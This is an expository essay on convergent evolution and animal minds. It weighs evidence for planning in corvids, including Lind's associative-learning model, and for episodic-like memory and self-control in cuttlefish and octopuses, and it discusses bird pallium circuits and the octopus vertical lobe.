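The numerator is usually fairly high, since people propose M because it would produce B. Most of the uncertainty is in the denominator. Suppose an animal that uses M would show B with probability 0.8. If limits on brain size, energy and learning time reduce the probability that an animal using A would show B to 0.04, the ratio is 20. If that probability is instead 0.4, the ratio is 2. Someone who initially gave M a 10% chance should raise it to 69% in the first case but only 18% in the second.

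Physics sometimes limits the number of possible solutions to a biological problem. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that only a few kinds of energy, such as light and sound, can give an animal a detailed picture of its surroundings in real time, and that few biological structures can make use of them. The major types of eye have therefore evolved repeatedly in distant branches of the animal kingdom. By contrast, many unrelated proteins can bind to ice and stop it from rupturing cells, and animals, plants, fungi and bacteria use a wide range of them. A fish's survival in freezing water is therefore weak evidence about which protein protects it.

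If Lind is right that an attraction to previously rewarded objects would lead to the same choice, the ravens that chose a stone over food are closer to the antifreeze case, and the ratio is near 1. Repeating the test on a dozen other species would not help, because the same two explanations would be available for each.

More cases do help when researchers can identify the mechanism inside each one. Suppose they examine five lineages that evolved B and find M in all of them. If A could have served equally well, and the five origins were independent, the chance of all five having M would be one in 32. The finding would then be good evidence that M has some advantage or that workable alternatives are rare. But if all five lineages started with the same inherited parts, and those parts determined which of the two would evolve, the chance would be one in two, and the five cases would be no stronger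 evidence than one.

A list of convergences cannot show how often a demand leads to a given solution, because it leaves out the lineages that did not converge. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that, among lineages that started from similar conditions, cases without convergence clearly outnumber cases with it.

Currie's advice to use close relatives is compatible with the need for independence, because the two serve different purposes. A researcher who wants to know how one primate's brain responded to island life should look at other primates, which share much of its development. Testing whether a demand forces the same solution on any animal requires lineages that share as little as possible. Questions about octopus minds are mostly of the second kind, since an octopus has no close relative whose mind we already understand.

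### Parallel evolution and deep homology

Biologists call it parallel evolution when lineages separately evolve the same trait using the same inherited developmental resources. For example, sticklebacks stranded in different glacial lakes repeatedly lost much of the armour around their pelvis, each time because the same inherited gene, *Pitx1*, was switched off. The reduced armour is convergent by the definition used here because the fish didn't inherit it, although they did inherit an easy way to evolve it.

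Many writers keep the word "convergence" for cases where the starting materials differ. In *Venomous Dinosaurs and Rear-Fanged Snakes*, Currie explains convergence in this narrower sense mainly by external factors, and parallelism by internal constraints. He illustrates the difference in *Comparative Thinking in Biology* with two imaginary histories. We would learn something about cats if several cat lineages had each evolved the gap in their teeth separately, but something about gaps and throat-clamps in general if a marsupial overcame the limits on its development and evolved the gap too.

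The distinction is not sharp. Any two animals share some genes and cell types, so the question is how much the shared parts contributed to the result. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two recent attempts to define a sharp boundary fail, and recommends accepting a grey area while distinguishing the trait from the developmental mechanisms that underlie it.

Deep homology is the main reason for the grey area. It means that shared ancestral genes or cell types help build traits that evolved separately. The best-known example in eyes is *Pax-6*, a gene that helps start eye development in animals as different as flies and mice. Their common ancestor very probably had it, along with the two main types of light-sensitive cell. One could therefore say that octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved separately from the same inherited genes and cell types.

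Powell and Mariscal think this goes too far. *Pax-6* starts the development of an eye but does not specify what kind. When researchers switched on the mouse gene in fruit-fly tissue, the flies grew extra fly eyes, not mouse eyes. The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates resemble each other in the lens, the retina and their arrangement, and a gene that also starts the development of compound eyes can hardly explain that resemblance.

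The shared cell types matter more, since no animal could evolve a camera eye without something that responds to light. If light-sensitive cells arose once by an improbable accident, complex eyes would be likely only where that accident had already happened. Powell and Mariscal leave open how probable such cells are. They reasonably conclude that complex eyes are a repeatable outcome once light-sensitive cells exist.

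The same difficulty is harder to resolve for brains. Researchers disagree about how much of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor, and about whether certain brain centres in insects and vertebrates have a common origin. All these animals also share nerve cells, which might make some computations much easier to evolve than others. If so, finding a computation in every large brain would not show that the task required it, because it might simply be something nerve cells do well.

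### General laws or shared starting materials

These cases are part of an older argument about whether evolution would repeat itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that if the history of life were rerun, the outcome would be radically different. Critics such as the palaeobiologist George McGhee reply with long lists of convergences. McGhee is confident that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark.

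Powell and Mariscal show that a long list of convergences proves little. Gould's view predicts much repetition, because lineages that inherit the same way of developing tend to evolve the same solutions. Crustaceans have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into mouthparts, but only an animal built like a crustacean can do that. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times. That isn't evidence about what would evolve in a world without ants. A few convergences between animals with very different bodies are stronger evidence than dozens like these.

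They suggest judging each case by how specific the shared trait is, how independent its origins were, and how widespread the conditions for it are. A streamlined body does well on the last two, since water resists movement everywhere, but is not very specific. Squid share streamlined bodies and camera eyes with sharks but otherwise look little like them. The close resemblance between dolphins and ichthyosaurs is far more specific but occurs only among vertebrates. Image-forming eyes do well on all three counts, which makes them one of the strongest cases against Gould.

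On this evidence, the believers in general laws are right about some broad features that physics determines, and Gould is right about much of the detail. It is hard to tell which view fits minds, because nobody has found principles that constrain them as optics constrains eyes. One constraint does hold, whatever a mind is made of. If an animal's choice depends on something it can no longer sense, some state inside the animal must carry information about that thing. A cuttlefish that waits for shrimp only when shrimp is coming needs such a state, and so does a raven. But the constraint is weak, since a trace left by past rewards might satisfy it.

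Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, apply the pairing of traits with environments to cognition. They call behaviour flexible if an animal can change the rules governing it through experience. A male fruit fly that performs a fixed courtship sequence whenever it smells a receptive female is responsive but not flexible in this sense. If complex cognition and flexible behaviour occur together in similar environments across several distantly related lineages, then finding the same behaviour and environment in a new species would be some evidence that it also has complex cognition. Experimenters might then stop treating the simpler explanation as the default.

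The proposal is sound in principle, but it is circular unless researchers have established complex cognition in some lineages by evidence other than the flexible behaviour. Mikhalevich and her colleagues warn against a related mistake, defining a behaviour by its supposed mechanism. If researchers describe a raven's choice as "planning" from the start, they cannot then use that choice as evidence that the raven plans.

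Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that cognition is a separable thing that distantly related species could converge on. They argue that the brain has no line dividing thinking from sensing and movement, although comparative psychologists often treat the senses and muscles as mere inputs and outputs. In primates, areas that process vision extend through much of the cortex, and some also take part in working memory and in handling numbers. Because bodies differ so much across the tree of life, Barton and Barrett expect minds to differ too. They also note that people ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows, and suspect that researchers are looking for human abilities in other animals instead of studying the abilities those animals have.

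This is a strong objection to claims that crows and apes, or octopuses and apes, have converged on "intelligence", because the word is vague enough to cover almost any clever behaviour. It is weaker against narrow claims, such as the claim that two animals with very different bodies both keep track of how long they have been waiting. A researcher can say what information that would require, look for it in each nervous system, and check whether disrupting it changes when the animal gives up.

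## What do crows and ravens show about planning in a differently built brain?

The claim that members of the crow family plan rests mainly on three experiments, one each with scrub-jays, ravens and New Caledonian crows. In all three, birds prepared for an event they could not see at the time. Researchers disagree about how the birds did it, because a bird that had only learned which places and objects bring rewards might often make the same choices. Studies of the bird brain published in 2025 bear on the separate question of how far any shared ability could depend on shared brain parts.

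### Scrub-jays and breakfast

Scrub-jays hide food and recover it later, which biologists call caching. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether the birds would cache for a need they did not yet feel. According to the review *Time in mind*, eight jays learned that one room always provided breakfast and another never did. During this training they got only powdered food, which they could not cache. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole food items. On average they cached about 16.3 in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the breakfast room. In a second experiment, described in Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, one room offered peanuts and the other food pellets. The jays cached more of each food in the room that offered the other.

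The powdered food kept the jays from learning by reward that caching was more useful in one room. But they had gone hungry in one of the rooms, and a bird that caches more wherever it has been hungry would pass the first test without representing the next morning.

Attempts to extend the result have been unsuccessful. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that it did not replicate in Canada jays. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* tested whether the birds plan or follow a simpler rule of caching more of a food where it has been scarce. The jays' caching fit neither explanation, since they spread their caches evenly.

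Caching is also an awkward test of general planning, because jays depend on stored food and may have evolved a specialised way of providing for the future that works only for food stores.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

To get around this, Kabadayi and Osvath tested tool use and bartering, neither of which comes naturally to ravens. They ran four experiments with five hand-raised birds, four of which took part in each task. In the simplest experiment, the ravens chose from a tray that held three useless objects and either a stone to use as a tool or a token to barter with. After a 15-minute delay, they used the stone successfully in 78.6% of trials. They picked the token 143 times out of 144, and later exchanged about three quarters of the tokens they had picked. When the delay was 17 hours, they chose and used the stone in 88.8% of trials and the token in 95.8%. In two of the experiments,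 the tray also held a piece of food.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think this was more than habit. All the ravens chose the useful object on their very first trial, before they could have learned anything from the test. They also seemed to take the delay into account. When the tray also held food, they took the stone or token in about 73% of trials if they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and every time if they could use it straight away. If they had valued the object only for itself, the length of the wait should have made no difference.

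Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a critique the same year. Redshaw and Taylor's main objection, according to Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, is that the ravens could simply have learned to associate the tool with excellent food. The first-trial results do not rule this out, because the association would have formed in training, when the birds also found the other objects useless.

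*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of children that supports the objection. The children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. They had reason to value both, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. A young child could therefore pass without any foresight if the test offered one valuable object and several worthless ones.

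Osvath and Kabadayi rejected the criticism in a 2018 reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. The psychologist Robert Hampton still held in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019) that the experiment does not demonstrate planning.

### A learner that cannot imagine the future

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, the biologist Johan Lind turned the objection into a model and used it to simulate the raven study and an earlier one by Mulcahy and Call. In the earlier study, orangutans and bonobos chose a tool, left the room, and came back an hour or a night later to use it.

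Lind's simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One stores *v*, the estimated value of doing something in a given situation, such as taking a token when there is one on the tray. The other stores *w*, the value of the situation or object itself. Suppose the animal meets *S*, does *B*, and so arrives at *S*′. It then updates both memories:

Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = *α*[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

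Δ*w*(*S*) = *α*[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

*u* is inborn value, which food has and a bottle cap does not, and *α* sets the speed of learning. Both updates include *w*(*S*′), so anything that regularly comes before food becomes a reward too. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they sound a clicker before each treat until the animal will work for the click alone.

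In the bartering task, taking the token leads to a person, and giving the person the token leads to food. Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. With those settings, and ignoring a small penalty he attaches to each action, the values grow in training as follows.

| Training trials | Value of the person, *w* | Value of the token, *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
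| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

After one trial, the person has gained some value but the token has none, because it led to a person who had no value yet. On the second trial, the token begins to gain value from the person. After 35 trials, the number the ravens had in their token training, the token is worth almost as much as the food.

The animal then chooses each available action with a probability proportional to exp(*βv*), where *β* controls how strongly it favours the best option. Lind set *β* at 1 and the value of the small piece of food on the tray at 2. At the end of training, the simulated raven is therefore more than 50 times as likely to take the token as the food. It looks patient only because the token is what it values most at that moment. The model does not represent the later exchange, so the simulated raven does not plan even on the weak reading.

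The simulated animals' success depended on conditioned reinforcement. When Lind removed *w*, leaving a simpler model that learns only from immediate rewards, the animals never learned to prefer the stone or token and increasingly took the small piece of food instead.

#### What the model was given, and how well it fits

Lind assumed that his simulated animals could already hold objects, move between rooms and deal with experimenters. The ravens had five possible actions, such as "take tool" and "use tool", and could already tell the relevant objects apart. He also had to guess some numbers, including how much ravens value each food and how often they had found the useless objects unrewarding. The model therefore explains how a bird could come to choose the right object, but not how it learned to recognise or handle objects.

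He used the same learning settings for both kinds of animal, and the model still reproduced the ravens' higher success rate, because their training was longer and included practice with the useless objects. The model also reproduced the effect of delay. When a simulated raven had to wait, its first choice of the object brought no food, and it was fed only when it used the object later. Without a wait, every correct choice led straight to food. The experiment without a wait also came last, after the birds had collected many more rewards.

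Lind's simulation matches the ravens' behavior only loosely in places. Simulated ravens almost never take the small piece of food instead of the token, but the real ravens took the food in about 27% of those trials. The model therefore captures their self-control less well than its overall success suggests. This gap is not evidence that the ravens were planning, since assuming a different value for the food might remove it.

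The simulation fits worst with an experiment that Mulcahy and Call designed to rule out conditioning. Two new apes could earn a reward by carrying a hook back to the test room, without having to use it there. They brought the hook in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Mulcahy and Call took the low score as a sign that the other apes had chosen tools in order to use them. Lind replies that the link between hook and reward was less clear in this version, so any learner would have found it harder.

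There is also evidence that association alone does not explain success on these tasks. According to Kabadayi and Osvath, monkeys, which certainly learn by association, fail tasks of this kind. Lind suggests that species with the same learning process may differ in curiosity, attention or range of behaviour. That is plausible, but it could explain almost any pattern of success and failure until someone measures those differences and uses them to predict which species will pass.

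#### The same approach applied to caching

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, applied similar reasoning to 28 experiments on caching. Their simulated birds have varying levels of hunger, a memory of what they cached where and how long ago, and an adjustable tendency to cache each food in each place. When a simulated bird returns to a cache, seeing the place revives its memory of the food. If the food is gone or has rotted, the bird becomes less inclined to cache that food there. The tendency to cache in a place also grows slowly while the bird is hungry near it. This second form of learning covers experiments like the breakfast test, in which the birds recovered nothing during training.

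Brea and colleagues compared these birds with simulated planners. Before caching, a planner searched its memory for similar occasions, replayed what had happened next, and used the outcome to decide. The planners explained the data no better than the simpler model. This is impressive for the simpler model, though the researchers had to adjust its settings separately for each experiment because no single set captured how much the results varied. Both models can explain the existing data, and the researchers propose a new experiment in which their predictions differ.

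Their simulations also show that a single caching experiment can settle little. The model reproduced only about half of the key statistical results with as many birds as the real experiments used, but 85 to 90% with ten times as many. The failure with Canada jays, which involved six birds, could easily have been due to chance.

### Choosing the right tool for a particular problem

In Lind's model, an animal learns to value the object itself, which suggests ways to test the model. An experimenter could offer several tools that have all earned food before, only one of which fits the coming problem. Redshaw has suggested destroying the reward box in front of the bird, so that taking the tool would be pointless. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that the animals cannot learn during the test. In such tests, researchers sometimes also change how much the animal wants the reward, for example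 by feeding it until it is full. A planner should change its choice at once, whereas a learner of Lind's kind would keep valuing the tool until further experience changed that value.

Boeckle and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows with several valuable tools. Their team included both critics of earlier planning studies, such as Taylor and Suddendorf, and researchers who had interpreted such studies more generously, and they preregistered the design. The crows first learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to release it from a platform, and a hook-shaped tool to operate a dispenser.

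The crows then learned a routine with the tube alone. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one item from a box containing a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. When the tube held meat, the stick was the best choice. In other trials the tube held only apple and the box contained meat instead of apple, so the meat was the best choice.

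In the test, the researchers replaced the tube with either the platform or the dispenser. The crows had never practised the routine with either of these, and the stick was now the tool that had rewarded them most recently and most often. Of the nine crows that entered training, four reached the test. Three of them chose the correct tool in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10, and the fourth did so in 3. Random choice among the five items would average 2 correct. The three successful birds would still have scored above chance if they had ignored the ball and the apple and chosen only among the other three items.

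This is much better evidence than the raven study. The box contained the same five items whether the crow had seen the platform or the dispenser, so a fixed attraction to one tool cannot explain why the choices changed. At least three crows must have retained information about the particular problem for five minutes after it went out of sight. Lind's model, as he ran it on the raven study, does not include this kind of memory.

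However, the crows may have been using information about the past. They already knew that stones went with the platform and hooks with the dispenser, so a lingering memory of the platform could have made the stone attractive without any thought of returning to it. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they think it unlikely. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow then took the apple, that would be good evidence that it had been choosing the tool for later use. If it still took the stone, a remembered cue would be the better explanation.

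In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) also tested crows on problems whose stages were out of sight of one another. The crows had to use one tool to get another, and the researchers concluded that they kept the hidden parts in mind. This is further reason to credit the crows with more than object values, but keeping track of where things are is not the same as comparing possible futures.

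### Similar circuits built from different cells

In mammals, much of the processing behind flexible behaviour takes place in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of nerve cells. Birds have no such sheet, and their pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals, consists mostly of clusters of cells. One large group of these clusters is the dorsal ventricular ridge.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* traces a long dispute over how the ridge in bird brains is related to the mammalian neocortex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in the ridge resemble those in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Both could be right about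 what they observed, because Karten compared adult wiring and Puelles compared development.

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice, which are all amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles. They marked cells that formed at a particular moment in the embryo, then recorded where those cells ended up and which genes were active in them. The adult sensory circuits were similar in structure and function, but their matching parts came from cells that had formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo. The researchers concluded that the circuits had probably converged.

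Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. They found that some bird cells resemble their mammalian counterparts and others differ, although popular accounts can give the impression that birds built the same circuits from entirely different cells. How similar a cell is depends largely on whether it is excitatory, meaning it makes other nerve cells more likely to fire, or inhibitory, meaning it makes them less likely to.

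| Cells in the bird pallium | Comparison with mammals |
|---|---|
| Most inhibitory types | Conserved |
| Excitatory types in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory | Conserved |
| Excitatory types in most other regions | Diverged |
| Neurons in the mesopallium, one part of the ridge | Gene activity resembles that in deep layers of the cortex and in a nearby structure, the claustrum |
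| Some types in the nidopallium, another part of the ridge | Gene activity resembles that in the piriform cortex, which handles smell |

Even the conserved types occur in different proportions. In a 2024 preprint, Zaremba and colleagues reported that one family of inhibitory neurons, common in the mammalian pallium, made up only about 6% of the inhibitory neurons they found in chickens. They also called the similarity between mesopallial neurons and deep cortical neurons a previously unknown homology, but the published abstract reports only similar gene activity. The more cautious wording is sensible because gene activity can converge. The same paper reports that neurons in two parts of the chicken's pallium begin in different places, but their gene activity becomes more similar late in development.

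In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the DNA that controls genes in these cells. Quanta Magazine reports that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how the neocortex or the ridge develops. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved their circuits separately while using some inherited cells and genetic controls. This is a case of deep homology, which makes the similarity between the circuits less surprising than if the two lineages had started with nothing in common.

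The three papers provide less evidence about planning than some headlines implied. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied circuits that process sensory information, and none of the three teams recorded a crow making a decision. The birds in all three studies were chickens, which are poor at waiting for food. A raven must therefore need more than a bird's pallium with these cell types to pass a planning test. Other possible factors include the number of cells and how they connect.

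### What nerve cells do while a crow waits

The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and his colleagues have recorded from single nerve cells in crows performing tasks. In 2013 he and Lena Veit reported an experiment in which carrion crows saw a picture and then had to choose either the same picture or a different one. A cue on each trial indicated which rule applied. Each rule had more than one cue, including a sound and a visual signal, so the researchers could separate nerve cell activity related to the rule from activity related to the cue.

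The recordings came from the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area at the back of the nidopallium that many researchers compare to the prefrontal cortex of primates. Many cells there fired more under one rule than the other, regardless of the picture or the cue that had signaled the rule. The difference was weaker when the crow went on to make a mistake. Cells in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond to rules in a similar way.

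These recordings show that a crow's brain can hold an abstract rule and that the strength of the signal is related to what the crow does next. Like probing a language model, however, recording activity does not show whether the information is used. To show that the crow uses it, researchers would have to change the activity and see the crow's choice change as a result. Holding a rule is also not the same as planning, because a crow can follow a rule about what to do now without representing what will happen next.

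A 2024 study by Nieder's group comes closer to planning, though it recorded calls instead of nerve cells. Diana Liao and her colleagues trained three carrion crows to make between one and four calls, depending on a cue. The sound of the first call predicted how many the crow would make in total, so something about the full sequence was already set when the crow began. The crow may have represented the total, which would count as planning on the weak reading, or it may have learned a different way of starting for each cue. In either case the sequence lasted seconds, whereas the ravens and New Caledonian crows had to bridge delays of minutes or hours.

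### How far the convergence goes

Ravens and apes can both choose an object that is useless now and use it later, but it is less clear that this ability evolved twice. If Lind is right, ravens and apes may perform the same computation, but it would be an ordinary kind of learning that most animals have. They could have inherited it from a common ancestor and separately evolved only a readiness to handle objects and attend to people. The raven experiment would then be poor evidence that planning evolved twice.

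The New Caledonian crows make that explanation harder to accept for the whole family, because at least three of them made a choice that suited a problem they could no longer see. People packing for a trip do something similar, but they can also picture several outcomes and compare them, which nobody has yet shown in crows. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that crows and apes converged on the same computation, though the evidence supports this for using remembered information and not for comparing possible futures. There is no good case that they share the same mechanism, because the excitatory cells in most of the pallium differ and nobody has traced the circuit behind a planned choice in either lineage.

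## What do octopuses and cuttlefish show about minds with a separate origin?

Crows and apes may have evolved their cleverness separately, but both inherited the main divisions of the vertebrate brain. The last ancestor that octopuses and cuttlefish shared with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. They inherited nerve cells and many of the molecules that make them work, but evolved their large brains and camera eyes independently. This makes them the best animal test of what separate origins can show about minds.

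Their nervous system also follows a different plan. *Cephalopod Brains* describes the octopus brain as clusters of nerve cells, like those in other molluscs, fused into lobes above and below the gullet. Nerve trunks connect the brain to the arms. An octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, roughly two thirds of them in the arms, which can do a good deal of searching and grasping without detailed instructions from the brain.

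### Waiting for shrimp

The six cuttlefish that waited for live shrimp had first learned what three symbols meant. Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), put the two foods in separate transparent chambers. According to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, a circle meant that a chamber's door would open at once, a triangle that it would open after a delay, and a square that it would never open. When a cuttlefish approached one chamber, the researchers immediately removed the food from the other. All six animals tolerated delays of at least 50 seconds.

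The cuttlefish must have used what they had learned about the doors, rather than simply ignoring everything else at the sight of live shrimp. In the square-door condition, the shrimp was also behind a transparent door, and ScienceAlert reports that the animals did not wait for it.

It is less clear what they had learned. A triangle that always led to shrimp could become attractive in itself, like the token in Lind's model of the ravens. A cuttlefish might then stay near the triangle without comparing a later shrimp with the prawn it could have now. The experiment is good evidence of learned restraint, but it does not rule out this explanation.

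The team also trained the cuttlefish to associate one of two markers with food, then switched the reward to the other marker. Animals that had waited longer learned better. Chimpanzees show a similar link, and the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-learning cuttlefish pass snacking test* calls this "an extreme example of convergent evolution". Six animals are weak evidence for that claim. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual statistical test, and a healthier or keener animal might do better at both tasks. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge, so the sample may also favour cooperative ones.

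### Remembering what, where and how long ago

In *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish* (2013), Jozet-Alves, Bertin and Clayton tested whether cuttlefish remember particular meals. After a first meal, crab was available again after either one hour or three, but shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred, was available only after three. The cuttlefish took about 21 trials to learn to go to the crab's place after one hour and the shrimp's place after three.

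If the food had stayed in the same two places, a cuttlefish could have followed a rule such as "left after a short gap, right after a long one". The researchers excluded that rule by using new places each day, marked by identical targets, so a cuttlefish had to remember where it had found each food that day. It could still have judged the time by its hunger, which would have been greater after three hours than after one.

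The researchers call this memory "episodic-like". People who remember a meal can also relive it, but the experiment gives no evidence about whether cuttlefish can.

Kandimalla, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior*, showed how little machinery might produce similar choices. Their simulated cuttlefish has a table with one entry for each combination of two foods, three hours and 64 locations, 384 in all. When it finds food, it updates the matching entry *V* by

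Δ*V* = 0.1(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is 4 for shrimp and 1 for crab. The first shrimp in a given place and hour raises the entry from 0 to 0.4, and the second raises it to 0.76. After 50 simulated days with shrimp always available and 50 with shrimp only in the third hour, the animal mostly went for crab after one hour and shrimp after three.

But the simulated crab and shrimp never moved, so the model explains how a cuttlefish could learn the schedule over many days, which was the easier part of the original experiment. It does not explain how a cuttlefish remembers a location that was new that morning, and a table that changes a tenth of the way at each meal seems poorly suited to that.

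Octopuses did much worse on a version of the same task. In *Unruly octopuses are the rule*, Poncet and colleagues trained seven octopuses with pots containing a preferred and a less preferred food. Only one, Teddy, learned the schedule well enough to go on to the memory test, which she passed. The group tended to use simpler strategies, such as returning to the pot that had contained food on the previous trial.

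Even Teddy's success is weak evidence. To finish training, an octopus had to choose correctly in eight of ten consecutive trials, and Teddy's group, the second, had up to 80 trials to do it. An octopus choosing at random would succeed about 70% of the time. It would then have about a one in six chance of passing the memory test, which required 10 correct choices out of 12 within 40 trials.

The researchers had expected a difference between the species. Cuttlefish hunt moving prey in the open while watching for predators, so they may benefit from remembering when and where food returns. Octopuses can hide in crevices and eat mussels, which don't move. If this is right, cuttlefish may have evolved the ability to suit their own way of life, and it would be a mistake to assume that all large-brained cephalopods have it.

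### Leaving crabs when shrimp is due

Billard, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, tested 29 cuttlefish, all of which preferred shrimp to crab. In one experiment, each animal got a crab every morning. When shrimp also came every evening, the cuttlefish ate fewer crabs. When shrimp came on random evenings, they kept eating the crabs. After 16 days the researchers swapped the two schedules, and the cuttlefish changed their behaviour to match.

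In another experiment, the team gave cuttlefish shrimp every second evening. The cuttlefish learned to eat fewer crabs on days when shrimp was due and to keep eating them on the other days. Hunger cannot explain this, because they ate more crabs on the day after eating shrimp, when they should have been less hungry.

However, because shrimp were available exactly every other evening, a cuttlefish could have followed the rule "no shrimp last night, so leave the crabs". The experiment cannot distinguish following this rule from expecting shrimp. Following the rule would still be an achievement, because the benefit of skipping a crab comes hours later, when the animal has more appetite for shrimp.

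Billard and colleagues do not claim that the cuttlefish were planning. They would first want to know whether a cuttlefish will leave the crabs for the sake of an evening meal when it does not want shrimp at that moment. Others have been less careful. *Cuttlefish use the negation of dead prey to judge food value*, for example, lists future planning among the animal's known abilities.

### Learning by watching

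In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching one another. They trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, rewarding correct choices with fish and punishing wrong ones with an electric shock. Untrained octopuses that watched them then tended to attack the colour they had seen attacked. This was surprising because octopuses mostly live alone.

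Boal (1996), in *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, gives several reasons for caution about Fiorito and Scotto's results. Untrained octopuses came to prefer red without any reward, choosing it 53% of the time on the first day and 78% on the fifth. The octopuses that watched a demonstrator attack white are therefore the more informative group, but Fiorito and Scotto trained only 9 demonstrators on white, compared with 18 on red.

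Critics also proposed stimulus enhancement, in which seeing another animal attack an object draws the observer's attention to that object. An octopus would then attack the white ball without having learned that white balls bring food. A preference for red cannot explain why octopuses chose white, but stimulus enhancement can, and the experiment's design does not rule it out.

The experimenters may also have given the octopuses cues. They presented the balls to the demonstrators by hand, and as far as Boal knew, octopuses could see the experimenter in almost all studies of this kind. When she hid behind barriers and tried to train four octopuses to choose between two shells, she found no evidence of learning. She still thinks it more reasonable to conclude that octopuses can learn such discriminations than that cues explain every success. Another team repeated the observational experiment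 and got consistent results, but published only an abstract.

TONMO's *Observational learning in octopuses* describes an experiment by Boal and colleagues in which cuttlefish that had watched others hunt crabs avoided being pinched on their own first attempt. Cuttlefish that had only smelled crabs also avoided being pinched. Without the second group as a control, the improvement would have looked like learning from others.

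### How the vertical lobe stores what an octopus has learned

These experiments do not show what happens inside the animal. The best place to look is the vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus brain, which has about 25 million nerve cells. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* notes that octopuses were worse at forming memories after surgeons removed the lobe. Removing so much tissue could harm many abilities at once, but there is more specific evidence that the lobe is involved in learning. Learning to avoid a punished target depends on both the nerve fibres that enter the lobe and the lobe's capacity to strengthen its connections.

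About 1.8 million fibres bring mainly visual information into the lobe and spread it over some 25 million small cells called amacrine cells, which converge on about 65,000 large output cells. Strong activity leaves the connections from the fibres to the amacrine cells stronger for a long time. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation and consider it a likely basis of memory in many animals.

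In the octopus, the change seems to depend on nitric oxide, a gas. Strong input to the receiving cell switches on an enzyme there that makes the gas, which spreads back to the incoming fibre and causes it to release more of its chemical signal later. The gas also keeps the enzyme switched on, so the connection can stay strong after the input ends.

Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, mapped some of this wiring. They cut a small piece of one octopus's lobe into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced parts of 516 cells through them. They found that the amacrine cells are of at least two kinds:

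- **Simple amacrine cells** make up about 89% of the cells in the lobe. Each receives a connection from only one incoming fibre, and each fibre reaches only about 12 of them.
- **Complex amacrine cells**, which nobody had described before, make up 1.6%. Each combines dozens to hundreds of inputs, and they probably inhibit the output cells.

Signals pass through the mapped circuit in one direction, with almost no loops. Bidel and colleagues suggest that the simple cells carry information about particular features of a scene while the complex cells subtract the general level of activity. This would let an octopus recognise a target it had learned about even when the light became brighter or dimmer.

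They also propose how the circuit could let an octopus learn not to attack something. A shock to the arms sends a signal into the lobe, probably by releasing serotonin, which helps strengthen the connections active at that moment. The next time the target appears, those connections drive the output cells harder, and the output cells inhibit the octopus's tendency to attack. This restraint would be learned, but it need not involve any thought about a later reward.

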